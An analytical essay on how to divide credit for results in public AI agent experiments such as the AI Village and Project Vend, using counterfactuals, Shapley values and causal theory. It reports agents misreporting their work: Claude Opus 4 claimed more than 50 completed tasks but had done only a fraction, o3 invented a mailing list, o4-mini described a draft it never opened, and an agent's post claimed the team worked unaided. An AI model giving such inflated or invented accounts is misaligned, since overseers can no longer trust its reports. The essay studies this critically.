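# Who Gets the Credit in Public AI Agent Experiments: The Agent, Its Operators and Its Audience

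## Public agent experiments and the people who act in them

In a public agent experiment, one or more AI agents work for a long time on a real task in the open world, and outsiders can watch or take part. Since 2025, several groups have run such experiments, with agents that raised money for charity, organised events, kept shop and played video games, often for weeks at a time. One of the longest-running is the AI Village, which the non-profit AI Digest has streamed online since April 2025. The agents' first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible. In *Season 1 Recap*, AI Digest's Shoshannah Tekofsky announced the result as "Agents raise $2,000".

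The agents did much of the visible work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, set up the campaign on the donation site JustGiving, ran a Twitter account and sent out a press release. But other people had a hand in the $2,000 too:

- The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo proposed the format. AI Digest's staff built the software, set the goal and kept the agents running for about two hours a day.
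- During the run the staff replaced three of the four original models with newer ones. They urged the agents to do something other than write documents, and they prompted one model, GPT-4.1, to go to sleep because it was hindering the rest.
- Viewers wrote to the agents in their group chat. A viewer came up with the Twitter account's profile picture, according to Adam Binksmith, in *Introducing the AI Village*. Others asked for cat videos and maths tutoring in Spanish.
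- Donors supplied the money.

This doesn't make the headline false, but it leaves open how much of the result is due to the agents. An *agent* is a language model together with its *scaffold*, the software that lets the model act: the prompts, the tools, the memory, and the loop that feeds results back to the model. The *operators* are the people who set up, fund and supervise the run and can change or stop it. The *audience* is the outsiders who watch, advise, obstruct, donate, buy or attend.

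The line between agent and operator is less clear than these definitions suggest, because operators write the scaffold, which is part of the agent. Some developers have built tools specifically to help language models play Pokémon, and Binksmith points out in *How the AI Village works* that such tools make it hard to know how much of the problem a clever programmer has solved. A workable convention is to draw the line at the start of the run. Whatever the operators build beforehand counts as part of the agent, and any later act of theirs that changes what the agent knows, can do or is trying to do counts as an *intervention*. This convention doesn't settle who deserves the credit, since operators can give the agent a great deal of help before the run.

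### How the AI Village works

Each agent in the Village has its own Linux computer with an internet connection, and all of them share a group chat. The staff also give each one a Google account and an account on GitHub, a site for storing and publishing code. According to Binksmith's June 2026 description, an agent takes one action at a time. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with three parts: a description of its situation and tools, which the staff wrote; the agent's memory, which the agent wrote; and recent chat messages along with the agent's recent actions and thoughts. The model responds by choosing a tool, for instance to click at certain coordinates or send a chat message. The Village's server carries out the choice, takes a screenshot and sends the next prompt.

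A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so every 40 actions the scaffold encourages the agent to note down what to keep. The note goes at the end of the agent's memory, and a new session starts with that memory. When the memory grows too long, the agent has to shorten it, but not drastically, because the staff want to avoid wholesale forgetting. This works unevenly, and Binksmith mentions agents that forget they have a Twitter account and never tweet again.

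Memory also carries over from one goal to the next, which matters for credit. If an agent wrote down something useful that a viewer or staff member told it, that information can still help it months later, even in a week when nobody outside has contacted it.

The staff set a new goal on most Mondays with a message in the chat, and repeat it in the agents' standing instructions. In mid-2026 there were more than 15 agents, which ran for four hours every weekday at a cost of roughly $10,000 a month for computing and infrastructure. Besides the opening message, the staff typically sent one to four *steering messages* a week (interventions made by telling the agent something). Before an agent contacts a real person or posts on a site meant for people, it must submit the recipient and the text to the staff, who approve or refuse. Replies to people who wrote first need no approval.

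These figures go out of date quickly. Christine Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, gives a later count of 27 agents running eight hours a day. She followed the project as an outside observer but has also written a guest post for its blog.

AI Digest's own accounts differ on when viewers could write in the chat. Binksmith says the chat was open from April to August 2025. He says the early agents needed close guidance to make progress, and that the staff closed the chat once more capable models could act independently. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, puts the closure earlier, midway through a contest in which each agent ran a merchandise store. According to the timeline on AI Digest's website, that contest started on 26 June and finished by 16 July. The staff may have tried out a closed chat before making it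 permanent, which would explain the two dates, but that is a guess.

The two datings differ by only a few weeks, but agents did get help in those weeks. According to the timeline, they lost two days in mid-August to a form link that most of them could not open, until "a human" found the right address. That person may have been a viewer if the chat was still open, but was more likely a member of staff if it had closed. By either dating, viewers could not take part in the chat from September 2025 onwards. They could still email the agents, though Binksmith says few did, and could still donate, subscribe and buy.

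### The first Project Vend shop

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. They nicknamed the agent Claudius. The shop was a small refrigerator with some stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout.

According to its instructions, the model owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking it with products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The instructions included a starting balance, an email address, and the approximate capacity of the machine and the storeroom. The model was also told that people at Andon Labs would restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee and answer questions for free.

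Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change checkout prices, message customers on Slack and send email. Its emails reached only Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesaler and did the physical work, but nobody told Claudius this. The agent decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers.

Andon Labs was co-operator, hired labor and supplier. Anthropic had trained the model, co-ran the experiment and provided the premises, and its employees were the customers. They knew they were dealing with an AI agent, and Anthropic reports that they tried to get Claudius to misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. They also gave it business ideas, some of which it took up. Customers of an ordinary shop would have done less of both.

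The roles therefore have to be assigned to acts, not people. An Anthropic employee acts as audience when she buys a drink, and would act as operator if she rewrote the agent's instructions that afternoon.

The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business. But Anthropic thinks many of the mistakes very likely came from too little scaffolding, such as careless prompts and no tool for tracking customers. If that is right, the people who set up the shop are partly responsible for the loss, just as they would deserve part of the credit for a success.

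### Four things a success claim can mean

A *success claim* is a public statement that an agent achieved a stated outcome, with or without a stated degree of autonomy. It can mean that the outcome occurred, that the agent caused it, that the agent did it without help, or that the agent would do it again. Readers easily confuse these meanings, but evidence for one rarely supports another.

It is mostly easy to verify that the $2,000 was raised, because JustGiving counts the donations and nothing the agents or AI Digest claim can raise its total. Many outcomes have no such independent count. Tekofsky reports that 23 people came to an event the agents organised in a San Francisco park in June 2025, while the timeline gives about 25, a trivial difference. A more serious discrepancy concerns a goal from the same summer, when the agents had to test themselves on tasks of their own design. According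 to the timeline, Claude Opus 4 raced through more than 50 of them. Tekofsky, reviewing the year, writes that Opus 4 claimed more than 50 but had done only a fraction. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the timeline's summaries, which AI Digest warns may contain mistakes, and it seems to have repeated Opus 4's claim as fact. The evidence for an outcome should therefore come from outside the agent, and preferably from outside the operator as well, such as a payment processor's total, a receipt, or a head count by someone who was there.

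The same park event shows why causing an outcome is a separate matter. According to the timeline, free pizzas arrived just as the agents were trying to work out how to order some, but nothing in the summary connects their arrival to the agents' efforts. Showing that an agent caused something requires a chain of recorded steps from its actions to the result, and some reason to think the result would not have happened anyway. The second part is hard for a fundraiser because it depends on why strangers gave, but the chain of steps can at least be documented. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes a similar argument about tests of long tasks, where it says the unit of success should include "a durable evidence record" and not just the end result. In a public experiment, that would be the *run record*, the time-stamped log of messages, actions, software changes and outside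 contacts.

The claim that agents acted "without help" is widely repeated on little evidence. Supporting it requires a record of every channel through which help could have come. Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* said in late 2025 that the Village's models ran autonomously, with researchers providing only tasks and goals. That description does not fit the project's first months. Binksmith's own launch post said the models were running autonomously but with regular input from people in the chat. Agents also make the claim themselves. *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders*, a 2026 post under the name of a Village agent, gemini-3-1-pro, describes the team as working "entirely on our own", although it also reports that the $205 came from five human donors.

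Researchers' labels can also mislead. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments of this type and labels the human role in each. It gives the AI Village "Setup-only" and Project Vend "Monitoring". "Setup-only" doesn't fit well with several steering messages a week, staff approval of outgoing mail and the open chat of 2025. A single label is too coarse to describe that involvement. Lack of access to the facts is unlikely to explain the mismatch, since Tekofsky is one of the paper's authors.

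Their own experiment is a better model. They had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store, and they logged five manual interventions. They attributed four to Apple's rules, the team's own approval step or a software crash, and the fifth to the agent, which had lost track of login details it already had. They admit that blaming the crash on infrastructure was a judgment call, but reporting the causes lets readers dispute them.

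One run is very little evidence of how often an agent would succeed if it tried again. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time would still succeed on a single attempt one time in twenty, so at the usual 95% standard, one success rules out only success rates below 5%. Ten successes in ten independent attempts would rule out rates below about 74%. No public agent experiment of the Village's kind has come close to ten independent attempts at the same goal. Each model in the Village has one running copy with one accumulated memory, and Tekofsky calls the project "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment".

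The four meanings have no clear ranking. An agent might succeed every time with someone's help, or once without any, and which matters more depends on what the reader wants to know.

### Why operators run them, and why the credit matters

Operators run these experiments largely to learn what standard tests miss. Tekofsky argues that benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can grade, can't show what an agent does with a computer, the internet and a goal as loose as raising money for charity. Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could work for days or weeks without human intervention, because its economic usefulness depends on that. Andon Labs had already built a simulated vending business to test this, so a physical shop was the next step. Kapoor and colleagues add that what an agent can do today under favourable conditions, with people clearing obstacles out of its way,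 may soon be common. A striking one-off result therefore gives governments and companies time to prepare.

Human help is legitimate when the aim is to find the upper limit of what agents can do, since a login screen shouldn't end such a run. But Kapoor and colleagues also warn that without careful documentation of the help, headline results can make the agent look more autonomous than it was. In their survey, human intervention often determined whether a run succeeded, and often only the experimenters wrote up the results, with little independent checking.

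Agents can also get too little credit. In 2026 AI Digest had newer agents run a second charity fundraiser, and they raised about a quarter as much as the agents in the first. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) thinks the newer agents were far more capable but had fewer people watching, and spectators had been the main source of donations the first time. If so, a reader who judged ability by dollars raised would wrongly conclude that AI agents had got worse over the year.

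## What it means to say the agent did it

A party's *contribution* to an outcome is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that party, with everything else unchanged. That imagined alternative is called the *counterfactual*. If a fundraiser brought in $2,000 and would have brought in $900 without the agent, the agent contributed $1,100. Lawyers use a yes-or-no version called the but-for test, in which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Most recent definitions of what caused a particular event also use counterfactuals, an approach that Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, traces to the philosopher David Lewis.

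"With the rest unchanged" is hard to define, because taking one thing away usually changes others. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, the philosopher Ned Hall borrows a rule from Tim Maudlin: we imagine the world at that moment changed just enough that the event doesn't happen, then ask what would follow. To judge the effect of a steering message, we imagine that the staff didn't send it, but that the agents had the same memories and tools. Later events can differ. For example, the staff might have sent another message an hour later after seeing that the agents were still stuck.

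The alternative also has to be specific. "Without the agent" could mean no fundraiser, or one that a volunteer runs from a laptop, and the agent's contribution will usually look much smaller when compared with the volunteer's fundraiser.

### Why the differences do not add up

A hypothetical fundraiser involves the agent (A), its operators' steering (O) and an audience that already follows the project (U). The goal is the same whoever takes part, so nobody gets credit for setting it.

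| Who takes part | Money raised |
|---|---|
| Any one party alone | $0 |
| A and O | $100 |
| A and U | $300 |
| O and U | $900 |
| A, O and U | $2,000 |

Without the agent, the total falls from $2,000 to $900, so the agent's contribution is $1,100. By the same subtraction, the steering contributed $1,700 and the audience $1,900. These contributions sum to $4,700, more than twice the $2,000 raised.

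Of the $2,000, $100 needs only the agent and the steering, $300 needs only the agent and the audience, and $900 needs only the steering and the audience. The remaining $700 needs all three. Adding up the losses from removing each party in turn counts each pair's money twice and the $700 three times, which gives 2 × $1,300 + 3 × $700 = $4,700. The fundraiser would have made $1,100 less without the agent and $1,700 less without the steering, but neither number is a share of the total.

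The differences can also add up to less than the whole result. If two viewers each send the agent the same correct web address, removing either message alone changes nothing, but removing both might eliminate the result.

### Averaging over every order of joining

Game theory has a standard way to turn such a table into shares that do add up. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's value as "his expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Imagine the parties joining one at a time, and note how much each one adds on arrival. Do this for every possible order, and average. With three parties there are six orders:

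| Order of joining | A adds | O adds | U adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, O, U | $0 | $100 | $1,900 |
| A, U, O | $0 | $1,700 | $300 |
| O, A, U | $100 | $0 | $1,900 |
| O, U, A | $1,100 | $0 | $900 |
| U, A, O | $300 | $1,700 | $0 |
| U, O, A | $1,100 | $900 | $0 |
| Sum | $2,600 | $4,400 | $5,000 |
| Average (sum ÷ 6) | $433 | $733 | $833 |

Every row sums to $2,000, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. The agent's *Shapley value* is about $433, or 22% of the total.

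The general formula, for party *i* among *n* parties, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where *S* runs over every group that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of parties in the group, and *v* is the amount a group raises. The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of *S* have joined before *i* when the order is random. For the agent, the groups are nobody (chance 1/3), O alone (1/6), U alone (1/6) and O with U (1/3), so its share is $0 + $100/6 + $300/6 + $1,100/3, or about $433.

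In this example, you can get the same shares more quickly by splitting each joint gain equally among the parties needed to produce it. The agent gets half of $100, half of $300 and a third of $700.

Shapley's averaging is the only rule that divides the full total and meets three fairly modest conditions, which Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham list in *The Shapley Value*. Parties that add the same amount to every group should get the same share. A party that adds nothing to any group should get nothing. If the game splits into two separate games, such as two fundraisers with separate totals, each party's share should be the sum of its shares in the two.

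### What is wrong with the shares

The table has seven combinations of parties, but a real fundraiser shows the result of only one, the one with all of them. Someone has to guess the other results unless they can rerun the experiment with a party missing. The $900 for steering and audience is based on the assumption that the followers would have donated if the staff had appealed to them directly. But perhaps they follow the project only to watch AI agents, in which case the staff and the audience might raise nothing by themselves. Changing that guess from $900 to $0 gives the agent $733, the steering $583 and the audience $683, so the agent goes from the smallest share to the largest even though the observed result is the same.

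The shares also depend on how the accountant groups the parties. Suppose the steering and the audience count as one party, "the people". The people raise $900 without the agent, and the agent raises nothing without them, so the agent adds $0 if it joins first and $1,100 if it joins second. Its share is the average, $550 instead of $433, even though nobody has done anything differently.

Shares are least informative when no money would come in without every party. Jackson and colleagues use this case to explain why some weighting is unavoidable. Removing any one party would lose the whole total, so there isn't enough money to pay each party that much. The Shapley value then splits the money equally. If an agent spends three weeks writing a campaign, a staff member types in one verification code and a donor pays, each gets $667. That is a reasonable way to divide the money, since none of them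 could have raised any without the others, but it doesn't show what the agent can do.

A more basic mismatch is that the Shapley value does not depend on how the money actually came in. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) calls it "an a priori evaluation of the prospects of a player", meaning a judgement based on what each group could earn. Two fundraisers with the same table of possible earnings would have the same shares, even if the agent wrote every post in one and mostly forwarded the staff's drafts in the other.

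### Making a difference and doing the work

The but-for test has a well-known problem with backup causes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's aim was perfect too, so the bottle would have broken without her throw. The test therefore wrongly implies that her throw didn't cause the bottle to break.

Hall thinks people mean two things by "cause". One is *dependence*, where the effect would not have happened without the cause. The other is *production*, where the cause helps to bring the effect about. Suzy's throw is production without dependence. In his example of dependence without production, Billy escorts Suzy's bomber in a fighter plane. Hundreds of miles from her, he shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy, but nothing he did reached Suzy's plane or the target.

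Public agent experiments include both kinds of case. When the Village's staff prompted GPT-4.1 to go to sleep, they had the same role as Billy, the escort. If that helped the fundraiser, it did so by removing an obstacle, and the other agents still did the work.

The park event of June 2025 is closer to Suzy's throw. The agents needed a person to read their story aloud. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, Claude Opus 4 emailed two people who had signed up to attend, and both agreed to do it. But the reader was Larissa Schiavo, who worked with the AI welfare organisation Eleos and had answered a tweet by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two volunteers looked like backups, but they may not have been reliable. Schiavo writes in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she came forward partly because she expected other people to ignore the request, or to accept it and then not follow through. We can only guess whether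 the reading depended on her, but twenty-odd people were there when she did it.

Computer scientists have tried to capture both intuitions in a single test. Halpern and Pearl (2000), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe the world as a set of variables, with equations for how each depends on the others, and ask whether the outcome would change under certain contingencies. Halpern later simplified the test to three conditions:

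1. The candidate cause and the outcome both happened.
2. There are some other facts such that, if they stay as they actually were and the candidate cause changes, the outcome no longer happens.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a lit cigarette can be a cause of a fire, but dropping it and sneezing can't.

In the bottle example, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle with or without it. By the same test, Schiavo is a cause of the story being read, because if the two backups still don't read it and she doesn't either, nobody does.

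Michael Strevens doesn't accept Hall's split, and in *Causal Reality* he proposes a single underlying causal reality with two levels of talk about it. A report on an agent doesn't have to settle this dispute, because production and dependence need different evidence whichever view is right. A log of actions can show that the agent wrote the donation page, but not how much the charity would have received without the page.

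Whether dependence or production matters depends on who is asking. Hall argues that dependence matters for decisions. His example is a mediocre player who only wants his team to win and knows it will win if he stays on the sidelines. If he plays and the team wins, he will have helped produce the victory, but he should still sit out. A charity deciding whether to let agents run its next appeal is in a similar position. If the donors would have given anyway, the agents could do all the visible work and add nothing to the total. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can run a campaign at all is asking about production, so it matters less if the donors would have given anyway.

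Dependence is also a poor guide to credit when it runs through a chain. Suppose an agent makes a mistake, the staff notice and send advice that covers more than the mistake, and the advice leads to a success. The success would not have happened without the mistake, but it would be silly to credit the mistake with it. Hall has a similar example, in which Billy runs to stop Suzy from breaking a window and trips on the way.

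A *human-driven result* is a part of the outcome that came about through a person's decision or work and probably would not have occurred without it.

### Necessary, sufficient and enabling contributions

A contribution is *necessary* if the outcome would not have occurred without it, and a set of contributions is *sufficient* if the outcome would have occurred with that set alone, given the background. Both depend on exactly which outcome someone is claiming. In the invented fundraiser:

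| Outcome claimed | Smallest groups that achieve it | Necessary parties |
|---|---|---|
| At least $100 | Any two parties | None |
| At least $500 | O and U | O and U |
| At least $1,000 | A, O and U | All three |

So "the agent's fundraiser passed $500" is true, but the same table shows that the fundraiser would have passed $500 without the agent, though not $1,000.

An *enabling* contribution lets another contribution have its effect. The agents' computers and Google accounts are enabling, and so is a person's help in getting an agent past a login screen. Many enabling contributions are also necessary, so under the but-for test someone who spent ten seconds helping can get credit for the whole outcome.

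Nobody lists every contribution that made an event possible. People explain a fire by the match and leave out the oxygen, although the fire needed both. In Halpern and Pearl's approach, oxygen can be a cause only if the modeler includes it among the variables to explain, and including it might make sense for a fire on Mount Everest. They see this as a strength because it shifts the argument to which model is better. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2010) acknowledges that such choices are to some extent subjective.

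In an agent experiment, the choice of what to treat as background can change each party's share of the credit. The invented fundraiser treats the goal as background. If setting the goal counts as part of the operators' contribution instead, the agent and the audience raise nothing without the operators, because nobody has asked them to raise money. The $300 in the table becomes $0, and the shares become $383 for the agent, $833 for the operators and $783 for the audience. Leaving the goal out makes sense when comparing two agents with the same goal, but less sense when the claim is that agents decided to do something for charity.

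### Three hard cases

After the reading in the park, the agents tried to get pizza for Schiavo. By her account, they had decided to thank her with food, she asked for cheese pizza, and they tried one delivery site after another without a credit card. Then a man from a running group walked up and offered the group's leftover pizzas, in three Costco boxes. AI Digest's recap also mentions three pizzas, but it credits a viewer with the idea of ordering food and adds that the runners had been sitting out of earshot. In a chat message that appears in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, an eyewitness remembered two pizzas and told Claude Opus 4, "You didn't order anything".

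The accounts differ in their details, but on all of them the ordering attempt had nothing to do with the pizzas. The runners would have come over without it, so it made no difference, and no chain of events leads from it to the pizzas. It wasn't even a backup like Billy's rock, because without a credit card the order would probably never have gone through.

The agents did help make the guests' meal possible by organising the event, without which there would have been no hungry group next to the runners. It is true that the agents held an event at which the guests ate pizza, but false that they got pizza for their guests. A log of only the agents' side of the evening would make the false version look plausible, since it would contain a request, several attempts and then pizza.

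**An idea the agent would have had a day later.** Suppose a viewer suggests on the third day of a fundraiser that the agent open a Twitter account, and the agent does. This is an *adopted suggestion*, an outsider's proposal that the agent acted on. Suppose the agent would otherwise have thought of it on the fourth day, and that the account brings in about $50 a day from the start. Without the suggestion, the account would only have been delayed, and as Lewis wrote in a line Hall quotes, "It is one thing to postpone an event, another to cancel it." The suggestion is therefore worth about $50, however much the account raises over the month.

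How much credit the viewer deserves for the suggestion depends on the deadline. If registration for a matching grant closes on the evening of the third day and the agent would only have had the idea on the fourth, the suggestion is worth the whole grant. The viewer had the idea and the agent did the work, so it is accurate to say that the agent ran a Twitter campaign, but not that it came up with the campaign. The suggestion doesn't show that the agent couldn't have come up with it, because the viewer may simply have suggested it first.

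Nobody knows whether the agent would have had the same idea a day later without the suggestion. Notes from the day before that already mention Twitter would be decent evidence that it would have. Without such evidence, the accurate description is that the agent adopted a suggestion whose value is unknown.

Before the park event, OpenAI's o3 model invented a mailing list of 93 people, and all the agents spent days looking for it. Several people told them repeatedly that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching. During that time the messages contributed nothing, so counting them would overstate how much people helped.

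Advice that an agent ignores can still be useful evidence about the agent. If the agent fails after someone has told it the answer, missing information is a poor explanation for the failure. If it ignores the advice and succeeds in its own way, the adviser deserves no credit for the result.

But the agents eventually stopped looking, which complicates the case. They gave up after four days, according to AI Digest's recap, but the project's timeline shows users correcting them on day 63 and a staff member still correcting them on day 73. The corrections may have had some effect, or the agents may have run out of places to search. If the messages did work together, removing any one of them might have changed nothing because the others remained. Halpern's term for this, "part of a cause", fits better than giving each person no credit or giving all of it to whoever wrote last.

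### A percentage or a specific claim

Anyone giving credit for a single public run should make a specific claim. "The agent wrote the donation page and staff approved every outgoing email" is a claim about production, and an outsider can check it against the run record. "Without the steering, the agent would have raised about $300" is a claim about dependence, and whoever makes it has to explain the basis for the estimate. Either claim can be true when the other is false. "The agent deserves 22% of the credit" depends on all seven amounts in the table, six of which are guesses in a real run, and on a decision about who counts as a party. A reader who sees only the percentage can't see those guesses or that decision.

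There is still a case for percentages. An operator who can choose which claims to make could publish only true, flattering claims about what the agent wrote and leave out the staff member who kept it on track. With shares that must sum to 100%, the writer at least has to put a number on everyone they name, and readers can compare the shares over time, which they can't do with a list of claims. People also sometimes have to divide something, such as prize money or the cost of a failure, and they can't work out the split from a list of who did what.

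A percentage doesn't remove the serious worry about selective claims, because an operator can flatter the agent just as easily by choosing the guesses behind it, and those are harder for outsiders to spot. A better remedy is to require claims about the operators and the audience next to every claim about the agent. If people need shares, the Shapley value is a reasonable way to calculate them. They should publish the full table with it and mark which amounts they observed and which they guessed, so that anyone who disagrees with the $900 can substitute their own number.

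## Goals and messages from the operator

On some runs, operators make their largest contribution before the agents start. They decide the goal and its wording, the agents' budget and accounts, and whom the agents can ask for help. In the AI Village, most of this reaches the agents in a kickoff message, and these messages vary a lot. In June 2026, according to AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), the staff asked a group of agents to organise an event and gave them a city, a $1,000 budget and a week of an experienced organiser's time. The agents who organised the Village's first event, in 2025, got an eleven-word goal and no budget. They assumed they had about $2,000, Binksmith recalls in a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*.

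The wording of a goal also affects what agents do. In December 2025 the staff asked ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could in a week, and said an act would count only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents had counted 157 acts by Christmas Day, largely thank-you emails to strangers, and had received one warm reply. They had carefully checked that each email was sent. The request for as many acts as possible helps explain why they wrote to so many people. But the staff aren't to blame for the count, because the agents ignored the condition that would have kept it close to one.

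Operators can influence an agent's goal even when they let it choose. Earlier that month, each agent could pick its own goal for a week, but Binksmith asked them to choose something entirely new and suggested that they also clear their inboxes (AI Digest, 2025).

Strictly speaking, a kickoff message in the Village is an intervention, since the agents keep their memories from one goal to the next. For judging a single goal, it is simpler to treat the kickoff as the start and count only later messages as steering, but this leaves out any advice in the kickoff.

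### What a message can do during the run

Operators can write to the agents at any point, and messages with very different effects look alike when someone merely counts them.

Some messages correct a fact. When OpenAI's o4-mini joined the 2025 event team, it reported the length of a story draft it had never opened, and Binksmith told the model it was making things up. A correction contributes less when the agent could have found the fact itself, and o4-mini had everything it needed to avoid the mistake.

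Other messages explain the agents' surroundings, such as which tools work or what the staff will provide. These reduce an agent's credit the least, because even a skilled agent couldn't work out this information on its own. For example, it couldn't work out that the staff have a friend who is willing to film its event.

A message that urges effort gives an agent almost no information. AI Digest reports that on day 190 Binksmith reminded the agents to focus on their own goals and stop waiting around. If an agent does good work after such a reminder, the work is still its own, but the run no longer shows that the agent can keep working unprompted. AI Digest also describes reminders that failed. During a debate tournament in September 2025, Binksmith repeatedly told the agents to focus on the debates, but they kept documenting supposed bugs.

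The agents lose the most credit when an operator's message sets their strategy. Shortly before they settled on the 2025 event, Binksmith noticed that at least three of the four were usually writing Google Docs and getting stuck trying to share them, so he advised them to stop. AI Digest reports that the agents saved this advice with a flag against deleting it. They followed it but missed its point. Binksmith told Cognitive Revolution that they switched to writing documents in LibreOffice on their own computers, where the other agents couldn't open them at all.

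Operators can also veto the agent's plans. A veto adds nothing directly to the outcome, but it determines which plans outsiders see.

### The 2025 event

Tekofsky writes that the agents chose their second goal themselves, which is mostly true. They wanted to write an interactive story. The staff gently suggested that this was a bit underwhelming for a team of leading models, and passed on ideas from Twitter along with their own thoughts on choosing a goal. One of the Twitter ideas, from a stranger, was an event for 100 people. The agents combined the story and the event in a slogan, which Binksmith posted almost word for word as the goal on 15 May: "Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person".

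The writing took hours. GPT-4.1 produced the whole story in the chat, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned it into slides.

Finding a venue was much harder. o3 searched the city parks department's websites and found a 280-seat hall that required an application 30 days ahead. The agents also tried libraries, a recreation centre and a floor of the Salesforce Tower, but ran into permits, charity-only rules and impossible dates. One private venue quoted between $7,500 and $15,500. A free room at the Oakland library closed at 5:30 on Saturdays, and the agents had planned to start at seven. AI Digest counts only eight emails to venues in 26 days. Claude Opus 4, which joined partway through, sent four of them, and o3, whose main job was the venue, sent one.

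On day 70 of the Village, 25 days into the goal, Binksmith told the agents to stop spending time on venues, pick a public park, skip the permit and concentrate on getting people to come. o3 chose Dolores Park right away, and the event took place eight days later. AI Digest's recap says the staff stepped in "by day 20", which roughly fits if it counts only weekdays, when the agents ran. Binksmith estimated that the agents lost about 14 days on venues.

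The search for o3's invented list of 93 contacts took more time. It began when o3 told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up the list and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Claude Opus 4 later tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and got the addresses of the other agents and the help desk. On day 73, Binksmith told the agents they had not lost any sign-ups, and that one agent had probably hallucinated the loss and the rest had copied it into their memories. On day 76, however, Claude Opus 4 opened the form and found eight real sign-ups.

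The staff also told the agents that they would supply someone to stream the event, but the agents had to find anyone else they needed on site. Schiavo, who read the story aloud, said the streamer was a friend of the developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had promised her a comprehensive guide to running the reading, but she never received it. About an hour before the start, she received the slides, two posters and a QR code that didn't work. She brought a laptop and her own satellite internet because the park has poor reception. The staff must also have changed the agents' hours, which were normally around midday, since the agents were online that evening.

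During the reading, the audience voted for a story branch that led to a slide that made no sense. Schiavo asked the agents in the chat to fix it, and they corrected the slides while everyone waited.

### What is left of "AI-organised"

AI Digest's recap calls this the "first ever AI-organised event", and the newsletter version, AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, puts the claim in its title. Broken into parts, the event looks like this:

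| Part of the event | Who decided on it | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| The story | Agents | Agents |
| A gathering for 100 people | Agents, from a Twitter idea that the staff passed on | Mostly agents; about 23 people came |
| Meeting in a park without a permit | Staff | o3 picked the park |
| Sign-up form, website and publicity | Agents | Agents, after viewers helped with broken links |
| Livestream | Staff | A friend of the staff |
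| Reading aloud | Agents | Schiavo |
| Repairs during the reading | Schiavo spotted the fault | Agents |

The agents did most of the work and made most of the decisions. "AI-organised" is a reasonable summary of the table except for the third row, which matters a great deal because the event would probably not have happened in June without the instruction to use a park. The agents had gone 25 days without a booking. On the first of those days, o3 had visited the parks department's websites, but nobody suggested simply meeting in a park. The claim about June is still a guess, because the agents might eventually have thought of using a park, and a viewer had pointed out that the Oakland library took bookings online.

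The instruction didn't make the goal any easier, because the goal was to gather 100 people in person and didn't specify a venue. The agents had added that requirement themselves and didn't notice that they could drop it. Noticing such things is part of an organiser's job. Binksmith also made a decision for the agents when he told them to skip the permit. An agent might reasonably hesitate to skip one on someone else's behalf.

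The attendance is weaker evidence of the agents' influence than it seems, because Schiavo writes that the guests were mostly people she knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses. One guest flew in from Texas. The eight sign-ups two days earlier are a better indication of what the agents' publicity had achieved by then, though even those people may already have been following the project. Attendance fell far short of the goal of 100.

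AI Digest offers no evidence for the claim "first ever", and evidence would be hard to find because the claim depends on how much organising an AI must do for an event to count. A more defensible claim is that AI agents wrote a story and arranged a public reading for about 23 people, after staff told them to use a park and provided a livestreamer. Binksmith said in the podcast interview that attendees saw only the part that worked, and the title also covers only that part.

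### The 2026 fundraiser

The second fundraiser began on 2 April 2026. According to AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026), Binksmith's kickoff message recommended a charity that was "widely known and recognizable". The agents chose Doctors Without Borders (MSF). In a post for the Effective Altruism Forum's section for bots, the account claude sonnet 4 6 bot described the charity as "a cause we collectively identified as high-impact".

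The agents chose MSF from many famous charities, but the decision to pick a famous one was at least partly Binksmith's. A reader of that post would think they chose MSF for its impact alone. His advice was probably good, since strangers are more likely to give to a charity they've heard of, and Helen Keller International, the first group's choice, is less well known.

He stepped in again on day 378, twelve days into the goal. The agents had been celebrating because they believed they had beaten the first fundraiser's total, which they took to be $232, a figure from one donation page. Binksmith told them that the actual total was $1,984. They corrected their publicity, and AI Village (2026) notes in a post that the $280 milestone in earlier versions was still far below the record. Binksmith's message corrected a fact, but it also raised the target more than eightfold, so it may have pushed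 the agents to do more. The operators could have prevented the mistake by giving the first year's total in the kickoff message, where they invited the agents to match themselves against that year, and the agents could have prevented it by checking.

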